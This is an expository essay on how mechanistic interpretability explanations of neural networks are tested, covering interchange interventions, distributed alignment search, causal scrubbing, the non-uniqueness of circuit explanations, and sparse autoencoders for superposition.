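Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposal is that it computes a + b, stores the result at a certain location, and then adds c. Researchers run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6. They then run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), where a + b is 9, and copy the activation at that location into the base run. The network passes the test if it now outputs 12, because the proposed algorithm would add the 3 from the base input to the 9 from the source input.

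This is weaker evidence than it looks. Every number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. A less regular source, such as (4, 9, 5), does better:

| What the location really holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
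| a and b, stored separately | 12 | 16 |

The second source distinguishes the three orders of addition. However, no swap of the whole location can detect a network that stores a and b separately there and adds them later. Detecting such a network requires finding a smaller part of the location that carries a alone. If swapping that part in from (4, 9, 5) gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the network had not yet added a and b. If researchers find no such part, they may have missed it. A network might also add small numbers but look up memorised answers for large ones, which only swaps involving large numbers would reveal.

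Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share on which network and algorithm agree:

IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) with N[V ← s](b) = A[V ← s](b)) / (number of pairs tested).

The notation V ← s means that variable V takes its value from a run on the source s, while everything else comes from the base b. If s and b are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy. If they differ, the score can be lower. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that is right on all four possible inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, for a score of 81.25 per cent.

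Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number experiment on GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned to add numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They looked in each layer for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair, and the total. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number on its own. At layer 11, they could swap only the total. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, but the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other pairs' sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use the third number while processing the second.

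The total, by contrast, scored 100 per cent at every layer, even early layers where the network had not added anything. Swapping everything that determines the answer must also swap the answer, so the score gives no information about the algorithm.

Imperfect scores are also hard to interpret. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the score as the degree to which an algorithm approximates the network. Pîslar and colleagues are more cautious, since an algorithm that passes 70 per cent of swaps could be mostly right or thoroughly misleading. They propose assigning different inputs to different algorithms and making no claim about the remaining inputs. On a second task, involving 64 logical formulas, no single algorithm could score perfectly on more than about half the inputs, but two of the combinations did so on 75 and 88 per cent. However, the researchers used the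 results of the same swaps to assign inputs to algorithms. The combination shows where each algorithm works but doesn't explain why the network would treat those inputs differently.

### Learning where a variable is

In early studies, researchers had to guess which activations held each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that a wrong guess could hide structure that was there. Guessing is especially hard when a value is spread over several neurons. If one neuron holds a + b + 2c and another holds a + b − 2c, neither holds a + b, but their values add up to 2(a + b).

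Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns the location instead. It swaps activations along a set of k directions:

h_new = h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b).

Here h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, and the rows of the matrix R are k perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying by RᵀR keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. The search then goes as follows:

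1. Start with random directions and make the swap for many pairs of inputs.
2. Compare the network's outputs with the outputs that the algorithm predicts.
3. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the disagreement, leaving the network's own weights alone.
4. Repeat, then measure the IIA on new pairs.

Because the search looks for directions that make the algorithm succeed, success is less surprising than it would be at a location fixed in advance. The search may also find a dormant pathway like the one in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. An unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit, and restricting the map to straight directions limits this freedom.

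### Price tags in Alpaca

This was still a method for small models trained on single tasks when *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended it to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave Alpaca a price and told it to say yes only if the price lay between two limits. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

The researchers proposed four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. One first checks whether the price is above the lower limit. For a price of 1.00 and limits of 2.00 and 8.00, this check fails and the answer is no. Replacing the result of the check with the result from a prompt where it succeeds should change the answer to yes, because 1.00 is below the upper limit. The researchers searched for each variable in seven layers and at many token positions, and the number of directions was also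 learned during the search.

| Proposed intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| That check, and whether the price is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

A score of 0.72 is poor when there are only two possible answers. The two boundary checks beat random directions by 0.36 or more, while the other variables beat them by about 0.1. Each figure is also the best across all layers and positions, which inflates every row.

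The follow-up tests are more convincing than the scores. Directions learned with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 worked just as well with 2.51 and 5.51. They also worked when irrelevant text was added to the start of the prompt and when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False", with a best score of 0.83 in both cases. When Wu and colleagues ran the search on a network with random weights, it found alignments that scored up to 0.69, about what one would get by always predicting the most common answer, but those alignments scored zero on all the follow-up tests.

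So there is good evidence that Alpaca computed the results of the boundary checks and used them. The study did not explain how Alpaca compared two prices, which is most of the computation. A failed search also does not rule out an algorithm, since the network might store a variable in a way that no set of linear directions captures.

### Swapping whatever should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method of the same name in 2022. The researcher makes all the swaps that should leave the model's performance unchanged if the proposed algorithm is correct, then measures how much of the performance remains. This differs from changing a variable and predicting a new output.

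If a location holds a + b and nothing else of importance, then during a run on (1, 2, 3) its activation can just as well come from (2, 1, 8), because 2 + 1 is also 3. A part that the hypothesis calls irrelevant can take its activation from any input at all. The procedure applies both kinds of swap throughout the network:

1. Pick a reference input and start at the output.
2. For each part that supposedly holds a variable, pick a random input on which the variable has the same value.
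3. Compute that part's activation from the new input, applying the same rules to everything that feeds into it.
4. Give the irrelevant parts their activations from random inputs.
5. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the loss.

The result is usually a percentage of loss recovered,

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_model is the normal loss and L_shuffled is the loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A score of 100 per cent means that the swaps did no harm on average.

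Redwood Research tested an explanation of how a small transformer decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Its researchers had already worked out the explanation by hand. In it, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The explanation scored 88 per cent with a detailed account of the first two heads' inputs, 84 per cent with a detailed account of the third head's inputs instead, and 72 per cent with both. The run with both accounts could combine activations from as many as 51 inputs. Its loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.57 from a constant guess, although each mistake adds a lot to the loss when a network is very confident.

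The simplest textbook account of induction heads is that they match the current token with an earlier one. It did worse, recovering only 35 per cent in a two-layer model. The researchers raised this to 86 per cent by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and by including other routes through the first layer. The simple account was broadly right but left out much of what made the heads useful.

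Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that results like these led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. He thinks other researchers have little incentive to use a test that makes their explanations look bad. But a reply to his review reported that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well under scrubbing. A few months after the work appeared, a member of the team admitted being confused about what the percentages mean. For example, it is hard to tell whether 72 per cent reflects a minor omission or a serious mistake that many other inputs would expose.

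### How false explanations pass

High scores also have problems, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows with artificial programs whose workings are known. One program added four numbers in a fixed order, and the test compared 24 hypotheses about that order. Scrubbing worked well on this program, since correct hypotheses had zero loss and the loss grew as more of the proposed order was wrong.

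But errors can cancel. Another program added up a list of numbers and then wrongly added 2, so it was always off by 2. The last number in the list was always 1 or −1. A false hypothesis held that the program ignores this last number, so scrubbing swapped it at random:

- In half the cases the number stayed the same, and the error was still 2.
- In a quarter, 1 became −1, which cancelled the program's mistake and left no error.
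- In the remaining quarter, −1 became 1, and the error grew to 4.

The average error was still 2, so the false hypothesis recovered 100 per cent of the loss. Checking the errors on individual inputs would have shown that it was false. Such cancellation is more likely when the model performs badly before the swaps, because they then have more room to improve some answers.

Redwood Research identified a related problem with parts of a network that suppress a rule of thumb where it does not apply. If the test inputs include only cases where the rule works, these parts only worsen the network's performance, and an explanation that leaves them out can score too well. Scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data, such as "doctor" and "male" in Lee and colleagues' translation example.

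The level of detail in a hypothesis also matters. If the hypothesis is only that some part of a network sorts a list, any sorting method will pass. A reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that the test can distinguish two sorting methods if the hypothesis specifies the intermediate steps.

### Checking every stage

Interchange interventions and scrubbing both test an explanation using the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that this doesn't directly check the intermediate steps. They borrow an idea from the analysis of computer programs and divide the network and the algorithm into matching stages. For each stage i, the analyst supplies a function αᵢ that maps activations to values in the algorithm, and a function γᵢ that maps such values back to activations.

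They then state four axioms, each of which requires a match on a share of at least 1 − ε of inputs, so ε is the tolerated error rate:

| | Run the algorithm from the start through stage i | Run only stage i, on values read from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the values after stage i | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence |
| Write the values back into the network and compare final outputs | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |

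Prefix equivalence, for instance, is the condition

Pr[αᵢ(N₁…ᵢ(x)) = A₁…ᵢ(α₀(x))] ≥ 1 − ε,

where N₁…ᵢ and A₁…ᵢ are the first i stages of the network and the algorithm. Checking stages one at a time is not enough, because errors can build up. If each of 50 stages is wrong on 2 per cent of inputs, those figures alone don't exclude the possibility that the whole chain is wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues' main case study is a two-layer transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x is true or y is false", and the network must determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. With five variables, there are only 32 possible assignments. The researchers concluded that the first layer reads the clauses and that 34 neurons in the second layer then test the formula against various assignments.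 If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network classifies the formula as satisfiable.

The researchers described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simple description, a neuron becomes active if the formula is true under at least one assignment on that neuron's list. The other description used decision trees, which allow more complicated conditions. The simple description mispredicted the neurons' on-off pattern for up to 31 per cent of formulas, and the trees for up to 18 per cent. But when the researchers wrote the predicted patterns back into the network, the simple description changed at most 0.3 per cent of the answers and the trees at most 1.3 per cent. A test based only on outputs would therefore have favoured the simple description, even though it predicted the neurons less accurately.

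They also applied the axioms to Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, whose original analysis had tested the stages individually but not in sequence. The explanation matched perfectly, but its intermediate values are continuous, so the researchers had to decide when two values count as equal. At the second stage, they treated values as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When they rounded those values to one decimal place instead, the error rate rose to 1, which means practically no matches.

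The analyst must therefore supply and defend the stages, the translations in both directions, the rule for equality and the distribution of inputs, and each choice can affect the verdict. In the 2-SAT study, γ set active neurons to 2, well above the 0.5 that counted as active. Without this boost, writing the trees' predictions back changed up to 25 per cent of the answers instead of 1.3 per cent. A network that stores a and b separately could also satisfy the axioms, because α could do the addition itself. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

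### What sampled tests leave unproved

An explanation that matches a network on every sampled input can still fail on others. For the first layer of the 2-SAT network, the explanation matched on all of about 80,000 test formulas. The reported ε of 0.0000374 is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, so the explanation could still be wrong for about one formula in 27,000. This bound applies only to formulas generated in the same random way. A network that switches to another method whenever a certain rare phrase appears can get a perfect result on every test in this section if the sample does not contain that phrase.

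Even a large sample covers only a tiny fraction of the possible swaps, because each swap involves a pair of inputs. The price-tagging task allows about 250 million prompts, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ ordered pairs for each variable. Covering them all would take a proof about all the inputs at once. Even if a network passed every possible swap, Wu and colleagues would conclude only that the algorithm correctly describes its causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

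## When several explanations pass the same tests

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 cannot identify either number. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no conflicting explanation meets the same standard.

The logical operation XOR, or "exclusive or", makes a simple example. It takes two inputs, a and b, and is true when exactly one of them is true. One way to compute it is "a or b, but not both": check that at least one input is true, check that at least one is false, and require both. Another is "a without b, or b without a". The intermediate steps differ, but the final column is the same either way:

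| a | b | At least one true | At least one false | a without b | b without a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An interchange intervention can show what a particular neuron holds. Suppose the base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (1, 1), both of which give 0. If the neuron holds "at least one true", replacing its base value with its source value makes that check succeed. The other check still succeeds, so the network should output 1. If the neuron holds "a without b", its value is 0 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing.

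But the same network can pass the tests for both algorithms. Suppose the first layer has three neurons, which hold a, "at least one true" and "at least one false". The second layer has two neurons. One is active if both checks succeed and a is true, the other if both checks succeed and a is false, and the network outputs 1 if either is active. On ordinary inputs, the second-layer neurons hold "a without b" and "b without a". Every swap of the two checks in the first layer fits the first algorithm, and every swap in the second layer fits the second. Two researchers who studied different layers would therefore report different algorithms, each with a perfect score. In this invented case, each is right about the layer they studied, and a fuller account would include both layers. Other rival explanations may not always be compatible in this way.

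### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations meet the criteria that interpretability researchers use, in networks small enough to check the possibilities one by one. Its main example is a network that computes XOR perfectly, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

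They searched in two ways. The first started by looking for circuits, as Wang and colleagues did with indirect objects. They deleted every combination of neurons and connections and tested whether the remainder could still compute XOR. Eighty-five circuits made no errors. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations and with the labels of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits allowed 45,543 complete sets of labels in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

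The number is so large partly because one neuron can fit several labels. A neuron that adds two binary inputs gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible input pairs. It is an OR gate if any value above 0.5 counts as true, and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. Later neurons have to fit as well, which excludes some labels but leaves many.

The second search starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, as distributed alignment search does. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that would hold their intermediate steps. They found 159 placements with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. This result is more troubling because these explanations passed causal tests, whereas the gate labels only had to match the network's activations without intervention.

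The researchers repeated the counts on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. The medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

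Requiring higher scores would not help, because these explanations already have perfect scores. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. Training the network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The researchers suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and give causal grounds for anything it omits. An explanation that covers only one layer of the invented XOR network would fail this standard.

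These counts do not show how likely a published explanation is to be wrong. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that definition, the two accounts of the invented network conflict, although both are true. Logic gates with two inputs are also an extreme case, because they have only four possible input combinations, which rule out few explanations. A language model handles far more inputs and tasks, which should reduce the number of explanations that fit, but it also has far more parts, which should increase it. As one hint about the effect of scale, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Each circuit reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

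### When the map does the work

The number of explanations that pass also depends on how freely a researcher may translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. Distributed alignment search allows only straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that some map will then make any algorithm for a task match any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

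1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
2. No two inputs produce identical activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the map is powerful. If every input leaves distinct activations, the map can recover which inputs a swap combined. If every output is reachable from every layer, the map can produce activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. A complicated enough map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network works.

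Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable. They show that the second almost surely holds for a newly initialised transformer, if one ignores rounding errors. They concede that the third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice.

The theorem does not cover networks that cannot do the task, so the researchers tested some of those. They used the indirect-object task, Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and an algorithm with a single intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the larger models learned the task, yet with a flexible map the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, the flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task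 after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

One reply is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. Scores with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, which gives this reply some support. Sutter and colleagues find the pattern suggestive but admit that they cannot formally justify the inference. A linear map can also miss real variables that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in onion-like layers, though it reports no known case of a causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model.

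A match found with a linear map can also be false. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps connect causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations, the strictest kind of linear map in the study, could not recover meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

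Another reply is that a map should work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this with names that were not in the map's training data, and the score was low. The same safeguard exposed the false alignments in Wu and colleagues' network with random weights. It is probably the more useful of the two, because it does not require knowing in advance how a network stores things. But the flexible maps did work on new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs, so the protection depends on how different the test inputs are. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that even a match on every intervention can leave it unclear where a variable is located.

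### Two analysts, one network

Researchers studying real models can't list every possible explanation, but they can check whether reasonable people using the same tools would reach the same one. Mahale (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity* for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. If a provider used a circuit to do this, it would matter whether a second competent analyst would file the same account.

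Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

- the quantity used to rank connections
- the ablation method
- the corrupted prompts
- the performance measure
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that selects them

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the early, middle or late layers dominate and how widely the computation is spread. Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. One ranking option crashed every time. Of the remaining 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit.

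The main result is a flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements. If N analyses fall into groups of size n_c, one for each statement c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

If six of ten analyses identify early layers and four identify late ones, 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate F is 53 per cent. The actual flip rate was 73.2 per cent, compared with a maximum of about 89 per cent for nine different statements. The most common statement, reached in 41 per cent of the analyses, was that the early layers dominate in a widely spread circuit. The second most common, reached in 28 per cent, was that the late layers dominate in a small circuit.

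Standardising the performance measure reduced the flip rate most, but it was still 59.4 per cent. The random seed made almost no difference, so the disagreement has little to do with sampling variance. Circuit size mattered far more. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits of matching sizes. The discovered circuits therefore carry some information about where the computation happens, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably.

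The headline figure overstates the problem for good circuits. A third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. Such circuits are too inaccurate to count as explanations. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, because they touch every part of the model. The circuits between these sizes are the most informative, and they performed better but still led to different statements. These results come from one task in one small model, and Mahale had not yet run a planned replication on a second model when the paper appeared in August 2026.

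*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) examines when two models share a circuit. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Some were ordinary models, and others were required to have mostly zero weights, which makes circuits smaller and easier to inspect. They then listed the ten most heavily used attention heads in the circuits of each of two models, an ordinary one and one with 75 per cent of its weights at zero. To measure the overlap, they divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one.

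The overlap was 0.666, roughly what one gets if eight of the ten heads are the same. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order for both models, so both lists tended to include the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the overlap dropped to 0.028. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

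Other findings were more robust. Sheng and Fu ranked three training histories by the size of the circuits they produced, and each extraction method's ranking stayed the same when they repeated it or changed how it represented attention. They also removed parts that a model used for proofs combining several rules but not for simpler proofs. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler ones stayed above 99 per cent. This shows that those parts matter for combining rules. The claim that two models share a circuit is much less robust, because it depends on which parts the extraction method lists.

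### Stating what the evidence can settle

Lin and Liu ask for disclosure modeled on economics, where researchers usually state the assumptions they need to infer a cause from their data. They say a paper should list and test its assumptions, state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and explain how its conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

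Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers report a good score when they should defend an assumption. In distributed alignment search, for example, a high score supports the algorithm only if the search has found a real alignment, not one that the optimiser has constructed. Sutter and colleagues' untrained models show that a high score is possible without a real alignment. Lin and Liu judged that between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers in the larger audit reported a score instead of defending an assumption, depending on how disagreements between the two coders were resolved.

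Some researchers may find such rules premature or expect them to produce boilerplate. Lin and Liu answer that the rules do not impose a particular theory of causation, and that reviewers should look for substantive assumptions instead of ticking boxes. Still, listing an assumption does not make it true. Mahale's analysts could all fully disclose their choices and still make contradictory statements, although a reader could then see why.

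Joshi and colleagues want researchers to match the wording of each claim to the appropriate rung of Pearl's ladder. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That estimate depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates", which researchers may use by convention without intending a causal claim. The study is therefore stronger evidence of ambiguous language than of false results.

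Even at the right rung, an explanation may not be unique, because two algorithms can agree on every intervention that anyone has tried. Joshi and colleagues therefore also ask researchers to state the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that their evidence cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. For Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, researchers could claim at this rung only that some member of a large set of labelled circuits is correct, until a further intervention narrows the set.

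### Does there have to be one explanation?

On a pragmatic view, it may not matter that several explanations pass the same tests, as long as the one in use predicts what a network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this view a legitimate option. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

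Rival explanations of a network can agree on every test that people have run and still disagree on others. Suppose an engineer wants to turn an XOR network into an OR network, which should also output 1 when both inputs are true. If the network computes "a or b, but not both", the engineer can hold the check for "at least one false" at true. If it computes "a without b, or b without a", it has no such check, and holding "a without b" at true would make it output 1 on every input. The two explanations predict the same outputs for the original network on all four inputs, but they imply different ways to change it. Joshi and colleagues make the same objection to purely practical standards. Success on a test task is informative about another task only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second.

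How much of an explanation has to be unique depends on its purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model towards a concept may only require finding the right group of directions, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual direction. A claim to have found the algorithm requires more than either, so the pragmatic reply does little to support such claims, though it is a good reason to make more modest ones.

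Some apparent conflicts may also come from describing one mechanism at different levels of detail. McCracken and colleagues said this about the clock and the pizza, and researchers have had a similar dispute over networks that multiply elements of mathematical groups. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the statistics of the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found circuits with different parts that carried out the same computation.

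Mahale argues that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of prompts, almost exactly the rate their accuracies would produce by chance. Even the large circuits, with accuracies of up to 95 per cent, hardly ever failed on the same prompts. So the circuits are not interchangeable. They could still share a central mechanism but each lack different supporting parts, in which case they would reach right answers in the same way and make different errors. Comparing right and wrong answers cannot rule this out, but swapping intermediate values between circuits might.

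If several explanations remain, there may be good reasons to prefer one. As a minimum standard, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires an explanation to concern the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, describe a causal mechanism and be falsifiable. Researchers can then compare the explanations that meet this standard by their explanatory virtues, the qualities that scientists and philosophers look for in a good theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope readers will accept these virtues as signs of truth as well as of convenience.

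Scientists often choose between theories on grounds such as simplicity, and interpretability researchers can reasonably do the same. But such a criterion helps only if it clearly favors one explanation, and simplicity did not do so among the explanations of Méloux and colleagues' networks. Researchers also have less reason to trust simplicity here than in physics. Training rewards a network for correct outputs but usually not for reaching them simply, so the network may well have kept a redundant or roundabout method that a researcher who prefers simple explanations would reject.

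## Whether large language models have parts that can be read

Anyone who claims that a network runs an algorithm must say which part of the network holds the value at each step. In the modular-addition network those parts were a few frequencies, and in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit they were attention heads. Most of a large language model's weights are in its MLP layers, so neurons are the obvious parts to examine. But a neuron is useful in an explanation only if its activity means much the same thing across inputs. If its activity meant one thing in a contract and something unrelated in a recipe, an explanation that worked for the contract would not apply to the recipe.

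### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, showed that it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

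The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but more directions fit if they can overlap somewhat.

Suppose two neurons hold five concepts, as five directions spaced 72° apart around a circle. The network reads a concept by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction. If only the first concept is present, its reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are cos 72°, or 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes the false readings. But if the first and third concepts are both present, their readings are only 0.19 each, while the second, which is absent but lies between them, has a reading of 0.62. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*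 describes a similar confusion, in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple". Superposition therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together. That is plausible for language, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. A space with thousands of dimensions also reduces the interference, because it has far more nearly perpendicular directions than a circle.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, however. A network with two neurons could store two concepts along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there are only as many concepts as neurons. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a direction may also stand for one concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. For example, someone who had never studied thermodynamics might not recognise a direction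 that tracks entropy.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

If concepts are directions spread over many neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features. For a list of activations x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The list f has many more entries than x, often tens of thousands more, and each entry says how active one feature is. The matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction. Training adjusts the autoencoder, while the language model stays fixed, to reduce

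loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for sparsity. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Training does not specify which concepts the features should represent. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards from the passages on which it is active.

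*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders split some of that network's polysemantic neurons, which each respond to several unrelated things, into cleaner features.

But the loss rewards short descriptions of the activations, which need not use the same pieces as the network. Suppose a network stores colour and shape along two perpendicular directions, and a red square has the value 1 on both. A dictionary with the features "red" and "square" reconstructs this perfectly, with a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary with a single diagonal feature for "red square" also reconstructs it perfectly, but with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. If the dictionary has enough features for every combination of colour and shape, training will favour the combinations, even though the network stores the two properties separately.

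### Features that change with the dictionary

Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so it matters whether a larger dictionary only adds features to a smaller one. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested this in 2025 by moving features from large autoencoders into small ones. Some features improved the small autoencoder's reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Others helped only when they replaced features that were already there, which means the two dictionaries had divided the same information differently. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for "Einstein" into pieces that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the features in large ones are not basic units.

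Even with the dictionary size fixed, the features an autoencoder finds depend on the random numbers that training starts from. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. Two dictionaries for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only about 30 per cent of them. Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty above agreed more often than those that keep the k largest entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be read as the list of features the model really uses.

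A feature that disappears when someone retrains the dictionary can still be informative, since changing it may change the output predictably. But if a proposed algorithm uses that feature as a step, the claim about the algorithm fails the requirement that it hold up on repetition. Barez and colleagues list several other failures, including duplicated features and "dead" ones that are never active. Autoencoders can also find readable-looking features in networks with random weights, and simpler methods match their performance on some practical tasks.

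### Attribution graphs and a planned rhyme

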